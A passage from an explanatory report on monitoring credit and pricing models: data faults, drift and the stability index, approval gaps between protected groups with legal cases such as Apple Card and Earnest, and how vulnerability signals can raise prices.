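A lender buying these scores was unlikely to catch the error with the checks described so far, because the scores arrived on time, had current timestamps and fell within the normal range. Comparing each returning customer's score with the previous one would have been more useful. A score can fall by 25 points after a missed payment, but if thousands of scores fall that far with no new entries in the files, the scoring is at fault. Equifax could have caught the error even earlier by running a few hundred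 test files with known scores after every change to the code.

Credit files can stay wrong after the code that caused the errors is fixed. In a second error from the same month, Equifax's system duplicated debts in collection that customers had already disputed, affecting 46,400 credit files. Engineers fixed the code on 12 April, but the bureau did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November. A lender that stopped using Equifax files and resumed on the day of the fix could have kept counting some debts twice for another seven months.

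### When "up to date" stopped meaning "paid"

Accurate, timely data can also become misleading when circumstances change. In March 2020 Congress passed the CARES Act in response to the pandemic. If a lender let a borrower postpone payments on an account that had been up to date, the Act required the lender to keep reporting it as up to date. Britain and other countries had similar schemes. These measures protected people who had lost work, but "up to date" now covered both borrowers who were paying and borrowers who had permission not to.

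Suppose that before the pandemic, 20 of every 1,000 borrowers with up-to-date accounts defaulted within a year. Now 100 of the 1,000 are on a deferral and each have a 15% chance of defaulting once it ends, while the other 900 are as safe as before. The lender should expect 33 defaults, but its model still predicts 20 because nothing in the borrowers' files looks different.

The outcomes were misleading as well. A borrower with a deferral can't miss a payment, so while the schemes ran, lenders saw fewer defaults than they would have without them. A lender checking its predictions in late 2020 might have concluded that its model was working better than ever. If it then retrained the model on that year's loans, the model would have underestimated how often people who lose their jobs default.

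The law was public, so lenders could have discovered all of this without a statistical test. The best trigger for reviewing such a change is an event, such as a new law, a supplier's notice or a redesigned form, and someone at the lender has to be responsible for checking how each event affects the inputs. If the lender can tell which applicants have deferrals, it can send only those applications to an underwriter.

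### Why proof of drift arrives late

Drift is a change, after the model was trained, in the customers or in how their data relate to outcomes. Solozobov separates three types. Covariate drift is a change in the inputs, for example when a new advert brings in younger applicants. Real concept drift is a change in how the inputs relate to the outcome, for example when a debt-to-income ratio of 25% becomes riskier because employers start cutting hours. Prior probability shift is a change in how common the outcome is, for example when a recession raises defaults. The types often occur together, and payment deferrals are closest to concept drift.

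Only loan outcomes can confirm that a model's predictions have gone wrong, and they take months to arrive. Many lenders count a loan as in default when a payment is 90 days overdue, so a loan made on 1 January with its first payment due on 1 February cannot be counted as in default before early May. By then, a lender that approves 600 loans a day will have made more than 70,000 others with the same model. Most of the defaults will come even later. The lender also never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid, so it may never get the evidence that a model has become too strict.

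In the meantime, the lender must rely on indirect signs. Solozobov groups them into seven categories and describes what each would miss. His examples are mostly about fraud; the table gives lending equivalents.

| Indicator | What a lender could watch | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Score distribution | Share of applicants in each score band | The same scores now hide riskier people |
| Input drift | Incomes, debts, length of credit history | Same as above; harmless changes also set it off |
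| Model uncertainty | How confident the model is in its predictions | A model can stay confident while it is wrong |
| Disagreement between models | Cases that a second model would decide differently | Both models make the same mistake |
| Operations | Complaints, overrides by staff, cases sent for review | Slow; a policy change or staff shortage has the same effect |
| Early outcomes | Missed first payments, as a guide to later defaults | People who default early may be untypical, and the timing can change |
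| Substitute outcomes | Bounced payments, arrears with other lenders | Only approximate; needs checking against real defaults |

The first two indicators are the easiest to set up, but neither can detect concept drift unless the inputs change too. Solozobov rates the last four as moderately good at detecting it, though these ratings are his judgement, not measurements. Payment deferrals would have caused several of the seven indicators to fail at once. A borrower with permission not to pay doesn't miss the first payment, and a second model trained on the same credit files would have made the same error.

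Solozobov tested the first three on 590,540 online purchases from a public fraud dataset, divided into six periods of 30 days. He trained a simple model on the first period and altered the data in the other five. When he added random noise to three inputs, the monitoring detected the change in all five periods, whether or not he also changed some of the fraud labels. When he left the inputs alone and relabelled more and more of the frauds as legitimate, it detected nothing in any period.

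That last result was certain in advance, because the monitoring used only the inputs and the model's scores, which were identical with and without the relabelling. Such monitoring is mathematically unable to detect a change that affects only the labels, which is easy to forget when a dashboard shows no warnings.

The successes are less impressive than they sound. Solozobov counted a change as detected when his overall score for the quality of the evidence fell more than 0.05 below its value for the same period without the change. A lender can't make that comparison because it has no unchanged version of the current month's data. The overall score also falls over time by design, as confirmed outcomes get older. With the noise, it was 0.65 in the first period after training, higher than the 0.61 it reached a month later without noise. The separate measure of input drift gave a much clearer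 signal, dropping from between 0.77 and 0.95 on the unchanged data to zero with even the mildest noise. The test was therefore probably easy and provides little evidence about slow changes.

The paper's more useful idea for a lender may be that evidence about a model expires. In a simulation with no drift, Solozobov's score fell below 0.5, his threshold for insufficient evidence, after about a month without new outcomes. That timing depends on a decay rate he chose for fraud, and he expects credit to change more slowly. But a lender can still apply the principle by setting a maximum age for the model's last check against real outcomes, as it does for a bank balance.

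### The stability index and small batches

The most common measure of a shift in scores is the population stability index, or PSI. The lender divides scores into bands, often ten, and compares the share of recent applicants in each band with the share in a reference sample:

PSI = sum over all bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

Suppose each band held 10% of the reference sample. Among recent applicants, the two riskiest bands hold 15% each, the two safest hold 5% each, and the other six still hold 10% each. Each of the riskiest bands adds 0.05 × ln(1.5), or 0.020, and each of the safest adds −0.05 × ln(0.5), or 0.035, for a total of 0.11. By custom, a value below 0.10 means little change, 0.10 to 0.25 calls for a closer look, and above 0.25 means a large shift. Solozobov gives 0.2 as the usual alarm threshold and points out that such thresholds have no known error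 rates.

The index would also be 0.11 if the safest bands had grown and the riskiest had shrunk, so a lender can't use it to tell whether its customers are getting riskier. It also misses data that have stopped updating. If a bank rescores its existing cardholders every night using the same old data, the share in each band stays the same and the index shows no shift.

Small batches cause a different problem, because the index rises by chance alone. For small differences, each band's contribution is roughly the squared difference in shares divided by the old share. When nothing has really changed, these contributions add up on average to about:

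(number of bands − 1) × (1 ÷ reference size + 1 ÷ batch size)

With ten bands, a reference sample of 10,000 and a batch of 100, the average index is 9 × (0.0001 + 0.01), or about 0.09. A lender that checks the 100 applications it gets each day from one state will therefore see an index close to the first mark of 0.10 even when nothing has changed. Roughly a third of such batches will pass 0.10 by chance, and checking every day multiplies the false alarms. With a batch of 1,000, the average falls to about 0.01. The lender could pool ten days of the state's applications or set a higher mark for small batches. Either is better than applying the customary 0.10 to every batch.

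### How quickly do credit models go out of date?

Rahman and Tabassum provide some evidence on how much harm a lender does by leaving an ageing model in place. They used 1.35 million American loans made between 2007 and 2018, about 20% of which ended in default. They trained a model on the loans from before 2010 and used it to predict defaults for each year from 2010 to 2018, under four policies. Under the first, they left the model unchanged. Under the second, they recalibrated it every year, which corrects the predicted risks without changing how the model ranks borrowers, so a group's predicted risk might move from 4% to 6%. Under the third, they retrained it every year on the previous three years of loans. Under the fourth, they updated it only when the inputs had changed enough, and chose between recalibrating and retraining partly by how well the model was performing.

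| Policy | Ranking (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | Average error in predicted risk | Year-to-year instability | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | 0.608 | 3.5 points | 0.032 | 0 |
| Recalibrate yearly | 0.608 | 2.6 points | 0.042 | 9 |
| Retrain yearly | 0.661 | 2.5 points | 0.031 | 45 |
| Act on drift | 0.641 | 3.2 points | 0.029 | 12 |

Instability is the average yearly movement in ranking and error combined. Cost is measured in units of one recalibration, and the researchers assumed that one retraining costs five units. On these figures, acting on drift gave most of the benefit of yearly retraining for about a quarter of the cost. It involved one retraining and two recalibrations in nine years, or seven units, so the total of 12 must include the initial training.

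The advantage in stability is doubtful. The comparison covers only nine years, and the margins of error overlap heavily (0.026 to 0.069 for retraining in response to drift, 0.028 to 0.066 for yearly retraining). The researchers also chose their drift thresholds using the same nine years they used to judge the policy, whereas a lender in 2010 would have had to guess. And they assumed that the outcomes of each year's loans were known by the end of that year. Lenders can't know by then which December loans will default, so both kinds of retraining would probably do worse in practice.

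The difference in ranking between leaving the model alone and retraining it is larger, which suggests that models become less useful as they age. Some of that gap may arise because the original model was trained on only two and a half years of early loans. The decline after 2012 was gradual, so a lender that noticed it would have had months to build and test a replacement and no need to suspend the model immediately. The study can't show how a model performs in a sudden shock, because it averages whole years and ends before the pandemic.

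Yearly recalibration made the predicted risks more accurate on average but less stable from year to year. A lender should test each correction before using it, because a correction based on one unusual year can push approvals and prices in the wrong direction the next year.

### Which faults justify an immediate stop?

A lender has the strongest reason to stop at once when it can confirm the fault directly and the model's decisions are hard to undo. It can confirm a fault from an expired timestamp or a failed test file without waiting for loans to default. A high stability index is only a reason to suspect a fault, and suspending the model every time the index is high would give underwriters far more cases than they can review.

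| Fault | Response |
|---|---|
| Input for an automatic transfer is past its maximum age | Stop automatically; skip the transfer |
| Input for a loan decision is past its maximum age, or default values are far above their usual share | Stop the decisions that depend on it; let the others continue |
| Wrong coding or calculation, confirmed on test cases | Stop every decision that uses the result, including limits and prices |
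| A law or supplier has changed what an input means | Send affected customers to an underwriter from the day of the change |
| Stability index above its mark in a large enough batch | Review within days, starting with the feeds |
| More complaints, overrides or disagreement between models | Review a sample of cases |
| Gradual decline in ranking or accuracy | Review, then retrain and test |
| Early missed payments well above the forecast | Urgent review; restrict new lending to the affected group if another sign agrees |

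The stops in the first three rows need to cover everything that uses the faulty data and should last until the lender has cleaned that data. Cleaning the data can take months longer than fixing the code, as with Equifax's duplicate debts.

Fraud models need faster reviews than credit models. Criminals look for transactions that the model will pass as normal, and losses can mount within hours, whereas a slightly outdated credit model does its damage over months. In the Jersey regulator's example, the firm noticed only after a serious fraud that its fraud model had drifted. A payment firm can shorten that delay by having staff investigate a small random sample of the payments the model approves, instead of waiting for customers to report thefts.

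Each review also needs a deadline and a default outcome. If the lender has not explained a high index within, say, five working days, the affected applications go to the fallback until it has. Otherwise, a busy team can leave the review open for a long time while the model keeps deciding those applications.

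## When does an outcome gap between groups justify a halt?

A lender can measure an outcome gap quickly, but the gap alone doesn't show whether its model is at fault. Almost every credit model produces some gap, because income, debt and credit history differ on average between groups. If a lender paused its model for every gap, it would hardly ever use it, but waiting for proof of discrimination might mean refusing people unlawfully for years.

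Here, "groups" means people who share a characteristic that discrimination law protects, such as sex, ethnicity or age. Protected status is different from vulnerability, which can affect anyone.

### Four ways to measure a gap

Suppose a lender receives 1,000 applications in a month from group A and 400 from group B. It approves 620 from group A (62%) and 216 from group B (54%), so the approval gap is 8 percentage points.

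A price gap is a difference in what approved customers pay. On the $8,000 loan in the earlier example, an extra half point of interest costs about $70 over three years. The price gap leaves out everyone the lender refused. If the lender accepts only the safest members of group B, they may pay no more than group A on average, even if the lender overcharges them for their risk.

An error gap is a difference between groups in how often the model is wrong. The error that matters most to applicants is refusing someone who would have repaid. The lender can only estimate how often this happens, perhaps from how refused applicants repay other lenders.

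A default gap is a difference between groups in how often approved borrowers fail to repay. If group B's borrowers default less than group A's, the lender may be holding group B to a higher standard. This is only a rough sign, since each group's default rate also depends on how many very safe borrowers it contains.

These measures can give conflicting results even when the model's predictions are equally good for both groups. Suppose the model sorts applicants into low risk and high risk, and in each group 5% of the low-risk applicants and 20% of the high-risk applicants would default. The lender approves only the low-risk applicants and charges them all the same rate.

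| Measure | Group A | Group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants approved | 62% | 54% | 8 points |
| Price | Same rate | Same rate | None |
| Refused, among those who would repay | 34% | 42% | 8 points |
| Defaults among approved borrowers | 5% | 5% | None |

The lender could close the approval gap by approving another 32 people from group B, all of them high-risk. The default rate among group B's borrowers would then rise to about 7%, compared with 5% in group A. When two groups default at different rates, an imperfect model can't have equally reliable predictions and equal error rates for both. The lender therefore has to decide beforehand which gap will trigger a review. For loans, the approval gap is the practical choice, because approval figures are available at once and defaults take months to appear.

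### Is 62% against 54% a lot?

American employment regulators adopted the four-fifths rule in 1978 as a rule of thumb for hiring, and lenders have since borrowed it. Under the rule, a group's selection rate is a warning sign if it is less than 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. Here the ratio is 54 ÷ 62, or 0.87, so the lender passes.

A statistical test gives a less comfortable answer. The standard error measures how much the gap would typically vary by chance in samples of this size:

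√(0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 1,000 + 0.54 × 0.46 ÷ 400) = 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points

The 8-point gap is about 2.7 standard errors. If both groups had the same chance of approval, a gap at least this large would turn up in about one sample in 160. Analysts often use two standard errors as the threshold for doubting that chance explains a gap, but a lender that repeats the test every week will get more false alarms.

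The ratio does not account for sample size. With 100 applicants in one group and 40 in the other, the same percentages would be less than one standard error apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 100,000 and 40,000, even a gap of one percentage point would be more than three standard errors, though it might be too small to justify disrupting the service.

The ratio also depends on whether the lender counts approvals or refusals. If a lender approves 98% of one group and 90% of another, the approval ratio is 0.92, which easily passes the four-fifths rule, but the lender refuses the second group five times as often. Passing the rule is therefore a poor reason to close a review. A lender should look at both the size of the gap and the chance that it is random.

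### When the firm doesn't know who is in which group

American mortgage lenders collect and report applicants' race, ethnicity and sex, but lenders are generally barred from asking about these for most other loans. European lenders usually know a customer's age and often their sex, but data protection law restricts the use of data on ethnicity or health.

Firms that don't know which group an applicant belongs to often infer it from her name and address. Suppose 60% of people with her surname belong to group B and 40% to group A, so the odds that she is in group B are 1.5 to 1. If members of group B are half as likely as members of group A to live in her neighbourhood, the odds fall to 0.75 to 1, a probability of 43%. This calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated within each group, which is only roughly true.

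These errors can hide a real gap. Suppose the lender assigns everyone to their more likely group and correctly labels 90% of group A and 80% of group B. It then mislabels 100 people from group A and 80 from group B. If the mistakes are unrelated to creditworthiness, the measured gap shrinks from 8 points to 5.4, or about 1.9 standard errors. A lender with a trigger at two standard errors would take no action.

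The errors can also make a gap look larger than it is. Names and addresses tend to predict a person's group best in neighbourhoods where most people belong to one group, and those neighbourhoods may also be poorer. If the lender approves 50% of the group B members it identifies correctly and 70% of those it mistakes for group A, the measured gap is 9.8 points, although the true approval rates haven't changed.

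Where the law allows, a lender can check its labels by asking a sample of customers to volunteer their group and comparing their answers with the labels. The EU's AI Act lets firms use sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The lender should keep all group data away from the model and the staff who decide applications. It also shouldn't treat a small inferred gap as proof that there is no problem.

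### Comparing similar applicants

The next step is to find out how much of the gap reflects differences in debt and income. The lender in the example could sort its applicants by debt-to-income ratio.

| Monthly debt payments as a share of income | Group A: approved | Group B: approved |
|---|---|---|
| Under 20% | 400 of 500 (80%) | 128 of 160 (80%) |
| 20–35% | 156 of 300 (52%) | 60 of 120 (50%) |
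| Over 35% | 64 of 200 (32%) | 28 of 120 (23%) |

If the lender had approved group B at group A's rate in each row, it would have approved about 229 people, 13 more than it did. That leaves 3.2 points of the 8-point gap unexplained, or about 1.2 standard errors, which could be chance. About ten of the 13 additional approvals would be in the bottom row, where the gap is 9 points, or 1.7 standard errors. That isn't strong evidence either, particularly since it is the largest of the three gaps, but it gives the lender a reason to examine that row.

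With more data, a lender can use regression, a method that estimates the gap while holding many factors equal. The result depends heavily on which factors the analyst includes. For example, if the lender's pricing model overcharged group B last year, those customers now have higher debt payments. Comparing them only with people who have the same debt payments would make the effect of the overcharge look like a legitimate difference.

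Other lenders' past conduct can have the same effect. The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021) cites a 2012 settlement with Wells Fargo, which investigators found had steered Black and Latino borrowers into subprime mortgages while offering cheaper loans to similarly qualified white borrowers. Suppose two people each earn $3,600 a month and borrow $15,000 over five years for the same car, one at 6% and the other, because of discrimination, at 18%. Their monthly payments are $290 and $381, so discrimination has raised the second borrower's debt-to-income ratio by 2.5 percentage points and left her with less money to repay another loan.

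Credit files can also record one group's defaults more fully than its repayments. The Department explains that payday lenders often don't report loans that customers repay, but unpaid ones frequently appear in credit files. A model trained on these files can be accurate on average and still miss evidence in favour of people who have had to use payday lenders. So when a factor explains a gap, the lender still needs to check whether it predicts repayment equally well in both groups, and whether another measure would serve the same purpose with less harm.

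### Apple Card: an alarm without a finding

In November 2019, a technology entrepreneur wrote on Twitter that Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. Others, including a co-founder of Apple, reported similar experiences. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, reviewed both couples' files and raised the wives' limits to match their husbands'.

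The New York State Department of Financial Services investigated for 16 months. It ran a regression on the bank's decisions about nearly 400,000 New York applicants from the card's launch in August 2019 until the first complaints, reviewed thousands of pages of records, and asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The Department found that women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes. It found no evidence of intentional discrimination or of disparate impact, the American term for a neutral policy that has unlawfully unequal results.

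One spouse might be named on the mortgage and hold several cards while the other had only one card, yet many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms. The Department faulted the bank's customer service and transparency, particularly a rule, since dropped, that made customers wait six months to appeal their credit limit. It imposed no penalty and did not order the bank to change the model.

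On these findings, suspending the model for all 16 months would have delayed or disrupted many applications without correcting any discrimination. But the Department published neither the size of the gaps nor the factors in its regression, so outsiders can't judge how close the result was. It also warned that lawful credit factors can carry the effects of past discrimination. Its finding is good evidence that the bank treated similar files similarly, but weaker evidence about why women's and men's files differed.

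### Svea Ekonomi: a method that needed no regression

In July 2015 the credit company Svea Ekonomi refused credit to a Finnish man in his thirties who was buying building materials online. AlgorithmWatch's *Finnish Credit Score Ruling raises Questions about Discrimination* reports that an outside scoring service awarded points based on how common bad credit records were among people of the applicant's sex, age, mother tongue and place of residence. The man had no record of missed payments, and nobody asked about his income. He would have qualified if he had been a woman or a Swedish speaker.

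Finland's National Non-Discrimination and Equality Tribunal prohibited the practice on 21 March 2018 (EDPB, *The Data Protection Ombudsman ordered Svea Ekonomi to correct its practices*, 2019). It set a fine of €100,000, payable only if the company failed to comply. The company had six months to comply and did not appeal, according to the Finnish news outlet MTV Uutiset. Finland's financial supervisor, FIN-FSA, later summarised the tribunal's reasoning for other banks, saying that using gender was prohibited without exception, using native language was particularly reprehensible, and using age might be acceptable mainly for young people.

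Because the score used prohibited traits as inputs, the tribunal didn't need to compare approval rates across thousands of applicants. Men in Finland did default more often than women, but that was no defence. A lender that finds such an input should stop using it at once rather than commission a study of its effects. Six months may be a reasonable limit for enforcing an order, but it is a long time for a lender to keep refusing people on grounds it knows are unlawful.

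The method was also simple. A points system that anyone can read may discriminate as much as a complex model, so lenders need to check their fallback rules for prohibited inputs too. Some apparently haven't checked even their main models. FIN-FSA's *Thematic review on the assessment of consumers’ creditworthiness* (2026) reported that some lenders had not assessed their scoring criteria against equality law, eight years after the tribunal's decision.

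### Earnest: a stand-in for race

The student lender Earnest is a harder case because the main input at issue wasn't a protected trait. Until September 2017, its model for refinancing student loans used the Cohort Default Rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans. Like Svea Ekonomi's score, the model rated applicants partly on how other people had repaid.

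In the settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office alleged that this variable made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms. It also alleged that until June 2023 Earnest automatically refused applicants with neither citizenship nor a green card, and that the company had failed to test its models for disparate impact. Earnest denied the allegations. The document gives no approval rates or gap sizes, so a lender can't use the case to set a threshold.

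*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) reports that Earnest agreed to pay $2.5 million. The lender must also keep the Cohort Default Rate and school rank out of its models, end the immigration rule, and test its models and automatic refusal rules every year. The state restricted inputs and rules but did not require Earnest to suspend automated lending altogether.

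The settlement also requires Earnest to name "trigger events" for extra tests. Its examples include a new or updated model, credible complaints from employees, and changes in regulatory guidance. They do not include an unexplained outcome gap or a run of customer complaints, although Earnest could add both.

### The law on unintended discrimination

For decades, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main US fair-lending law, recognised disparate impact. The CFPB removed it in a rule published on 22 April 2026. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* states that the Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability. According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the agency had already stopped using the theory in supervision and enforcement and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination.

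The rule took effect on 21 July 2026 and remains in force while opponents challenge it. National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) began the first case in May. Two of the four plaintiffs test lending for discrimination, so they have a commercial interest in the outcome. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that the plaintiffs did not ask the court to block the rule while the case proceeds, and that the parties will file written arguments until 12 January 2027. Its lawyers expect the dispute to reach the Supreme Court, which they think may well side with the agency. In October, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) announced a second lawsuit. Rouzer made the announcement for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

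American lenders still have reason to measure unintended gaps. Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026) notes that they can still be liable for disparate impact under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans, and under many state laws. Massachusetts sued Earnest under state consumer protection law, but part of its case was that Earnest had broken that law by violating the federal Equal Credit Opportunity Act. That argument would be harder to make now. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act still prohibits intentional discrimination, including the deliberate use of a stand-in for race or sex.

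In Britain, the Equality Act 2010 prohibits indirect discrimination whether or not the firm intended it. A lender may not apply a rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage unless the rule is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. Avoiding loans that people can't repay is probably a legitimate aim, so any dispute is likely to be about whether a less harmful rule would have worked. An exception in the Act lets financial firms use age if they base their risk assessments on relevant information from a reliable source.

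EU directives prohibit direct and indirect discrimination by race and sex in services, including credit. From November 2026, a revised consumer credit directive also bars discriminatory conditions on wider grounds such as age, disability and language, though lenders may still offer different terms for objective reasons. A gap that is lawful on an American car loan might therefore be unlawful in Europe.

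### Stop at once, or investigate first?

The case for stopping at once is that the lender keeps refusing applicants while analysts investigate, and a year later it often can't find those applicants to give them back the chance they lost. The lender also has an incentive to prolong the investigation, since the model is making money. Once the EU's duty to suspend applies, a serious unexplained gap may legally require a lender there to stop.

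The main objection to a halt is that the fallback may be no fairer. If the lender in the example replaced its model with a rule that approved everyone with a debt-to-income ratio up to 35% and refused the rest, it would approve 80% of group A and 70% of group B, widening the gap from 8 points to 10. Sending every case to underwriters doesn't guarantee a smaller gap either, because they have biases of their own.

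A pause can also harm more people than the fault. The model's unexplained gap means at most about 13 fewer approvals a month for group B. If the fallback wrongly refused two more applicants in every hundred, it would harm 28 people, eight of them in group B. If the 13 refusals are unlawful discrimination, the lender generally can't justify them by pointing to the convenience of others. But while the lender doesn't know whether they are discrimination or chance, the harm a pause could do is a good reason to look for a narrower response.

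The lender can usually start examining the data on the first day. It should recount the applications, check how it assigned people to groups, and count the filled-in values for each group separately. If a bank used mainly by group B has dropped out of the income feed, the filled-in incomes may account for the gap. Such a dropout is a data fault, so the lender can stop the affected decisions straight away.

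If the data are sound, the lender should look for the input or segment responsible. Analysts can rescore the refused applications, setting one input at a time to a typical value, and see which change produces the most approvals in group B. In the example, they would start with applicants whose debt payments exceed 35% of income. They should also compare predicted with actual defaults for each group. If the model predicts that 8% of group B's borrowers will default and only 5% do, it is overstating their risk.

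While analysts investigate the gap, the lender can stop the model from refusing anyone in the suspect segment but still let it approve applicants. That would send 228 refusals a month to underwriters, about two days' work for the team of ten described earlier. The underwriters must review both groups' refusals, because choosing cases by group would itself be discrimination. American lenders generally have 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant of a decision, which leaves time only for a short review. If the analysts trace the gap to one input, the lender can switch to a tested version of the model without it.

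A full pause makes sense if the gap is large, appears across most segments and remains unexplained at the deadline. It also makes sense if underwriters keep overturning group B's refusals in more than one segment, or if the model relies on a prohibited trait that the lender can't remove safely. Based on the figures in the worked example, the lender should review the high-debt refusals and collect another month of data, but it doesn't yet have a good case for suspending the whole model.

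### The search for a less discriminatory model

Two models can rank borrowers almost equally well and still approve different people, so a lender can look for one with a smaller approval gap between groups. It might train 200 versions with different inputs, weights and settings, or add a penalty during training for differences between groups. Suppose the current model scores 0.740 on a measure of ranking where 1 is perfect, with an approval gap of 8 percentage points, and another version scores 0.738 with a gap of 5. Switching to the second version would narrow the gap with very little loss of accuracy.

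Where disparate-impact law still applies, searching for a less discriminatory alternative can matter in court, because a policy with a sound business reason may still be unlawful if such an alternative would have served the same purpose. The law is less clear on how far an American lender may use group data to choose between models, since a critic could call that choice intentional discrimination.

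The version with the smallest gap still needs validation. If analysts compared 200 versions on the same 1,400 applicants, its result is probably partly luck, and the gap is likely to be wider among next month's applicants. It may also narrow the gap between women and men while widening the one between younger and older applicants. Even if its overall ranking of applicants is almost unchanged, it may underestimate risk for the additional people it approves, some of whom would then take on debts they can't repay.

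Before a shadow run, the lender should therefore test the chosen version on later applications that it did not use in the search, checking predicted defaults and several kinds of gap. Until it has done so, the version is a poor emergency replacement for a suspended model, however good its fairness figures look.

Goldman Sachs tried a more limited alternative after launching Apple Card. It gave some applicants with little or no credit history, whom it would otherwise have refused, the option of having their Apple device purchases considered. The bank capped their credit lines at $2,500, which limited both its losses and theirs while it learned whether the data helped. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, the bank concluded that the data did not make its decisions more accurate and ended the programme.

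## What should happen when signs of vulnerability affect a price?

A lender can treat women and men alike and still overcharge vulnerable customers, such as people who are ill, recently bereaved or short of money. Around half of UK adults show at least one characteristic of vulnerability, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Duty And Vulnerable Customers* (2026).

### Support, cost and margin

Suppose a woman phones her bank to say that her husband has died. The bank can use this information to support her, for example by holding back collections letters or having a trained person take her calls. It can also revise its estimate of what she will cost, since a household that has lost one of two incomes is more likely to miss payments. Or it can raise its margin, the part of the price above expected cost, because someone arranging a funeral is unlikely to compare interest rates.

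The clearest ground for a halt is raising the margin on a vulnerable customer who costs no more to serve. The bank can charge her more only because she is in no state to look elsewhere. There are fair arguments for letting firms charge by willingness to pay in general, but they do little to justify charging people more because they are ill or grieving. Firms usually point out that customers who don't shop around help to fund cheap deals for those who do, some of whom are poor. Many people who never switch are also just busy, or rich enough not to care.

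Prices that reflect a customer's expected cost are harder to judge. A lender that ignores a drop of half in an applicant's income will make loans that people can't repay, and it will recover the losses from its other customers, some of whom are vulnerable too. If it can't charge more for a higher risk, it may refuse the loan. Life insurers ask about illness openly, and most applicants expect their answers to affect the premium.

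But a higher price can help cause the default it was meant to cover. On the $8,000 loan in the earlier example, raising the rate from 14.9% to 24.9% adds about $41 to a monthly payment of $277. The signal may also be out of date, because a widow's finances may recover once a pension or life insurance policy pays out. And if customers learn that telling the bank about an illness raises their rate, they will stop disclosing illnesses, and the bank will lose the chance to help them.

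Data protection law also limits this use. In a joint statement, Britain's financial conduct and data protection regulators, the FCA and ICO (2026), expect firms to be clear with customers about why they process vulnerability data. Health data needs an additional legal justification. A British bank that recorded a bereavement in order to offer support therefore can't use that record to set prices without telling the customer.

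A reasonable compromise is to base the price on her drop in income, which the bank can ask about when she applies for a loan, and to leave out the support record. She then pays the same as anyone else with that income and those debts. Some lenders will object that the support record predicts default better than income alone. If the record is lawful to use and the lender can show that it predicts real costs, a review is appropriate, but an immediate halt would be hard to justify.

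### How a support record ends up in a price

Many firms keep one profile of each customer and share it among all their systems. Suppose a support agent ticks a box marked "bereaved" in March, and in June an analyst retrains the pricing model on all 400 fields in the profile, including that one. The model could then charge bereaved people more, though neither the agent nor the analyst intended it.

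Removing the box that records a customer's vulnerability may not stop vulnerability from affecting the price, because other inputs can act as proxies for it. Someone who applies for small loans at two in the morning may be in serious money trouble, but they may also just work nights. A customer who hasn't switched insurer for nine years may have dementia or may be satisfied with the insurer.

The FCA and ICO describe a similar accident in loan approvals. A lender compared its refusals with the support needs applicants had mentioned and found that it was declining people with extra mobility needs at a high rate. Its system automatically turned down applicants whose main income was benefits. The lender could find this only because it had recorded the support needs.

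Price optimisation is the least visible way for signs of vulnerability to affect a price. The software searches for the price with the highest expected profit, combining an estimate of what each customer will cost the firm with a model, trained on past offers, of how likely the customer is to accept each price. If bereaved customers have tended to accept high prices, the model predicts that similar customers will too, and the software raises their prices. When they accept, the firm adds those sales to the training data, which strengthens the pattern.

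### Two renewals at the same cost

Suppose an insurer expects two home insurance customers, Anna and Brian, to cost £300 each next year in claims and administration. Anna compares quotes every year. Brian has renewed nine times without comparing quotes, and he recently told the insurer that his wife had died. For each of three prices, the insurer's price optimiser multiplies the margin by the chance that the customer renews.

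| Renewal price | Anna renews | Expected margin from Anna | Brian renews | Expected margin from Brian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £330 | 90% | £27 | 97% | £29 |
| £360 | 60% | £36 | 95% | £57 |
| £420 | 20% | £24 | 88% | £106 |

The optimiser offers Anna £360 and Brian £420. He pays £60 more for the same cover at the same risk, and the insurer's margin is 40% of expected cost on his policy and 20% on hers. The table doesn't show whether his bereavement contributed to the higher price, because his nine renewals alone might explain it.

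### Four tests for a hidden effect

An insurer that wants to know whether its pricing harms vulnerable customers should probably start by comparing margins, since that measures the harm directly, whatever its cause. For each customer, analysts subtract the expected cost from the price and divide the result by the expected cost. They then compare the margins of customers who have a vulnerability flag, such as the ticked box, with the margins of those who don't.

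The test's weak point is the cost estimate. If the insurer's model wrongly puts Brian's expected cost at £350, his margin appears to be 20%, the same as Anna's, and the overcharge doesn't show. Analysts therefore need to check predicted costs against actual claims for each group. An average can also hide a few very high margins among many low ones. The price must also include fees. Legal 500's *Consumer Duty Under The Spotlight* (2026) reports that the FCA wants firms to assess the total price over a product's life, including charges that arise only in some circumstances. A lender could charge everyone the same interest rate and still make most of its profit from late fees paid by people in trouble.

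If the margins differ, the insurer needs to find the cause. Analysts can trace every pricing input, including the inputs to the acceptance model, back to the system that produced it. This may take only a few days, and it can prove that a support record reaches the price. It will miss proxies, because a field such as "years since last quote" looks like ordinary commercial data. It will also miss the inputs to any score bought from a supplier who won't disclose them.

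Analysts can also reprice the same customer with the signal removed. If they clear Brian's bereavement flag, change nothing else and get £360, the flag explains the whole difference. If the price stays at £420, the flag may have played no part, or his renewal history may carry the same information. Another test is to give every customer Anna's chances of renewing. If Brian's price falls to £360, the overcharge came from the acceptance model, though this doesn't show which of its inputs was responsible. Analysts should check individual prices as well as the average, because increases for some customers can cancel out reductions for others.

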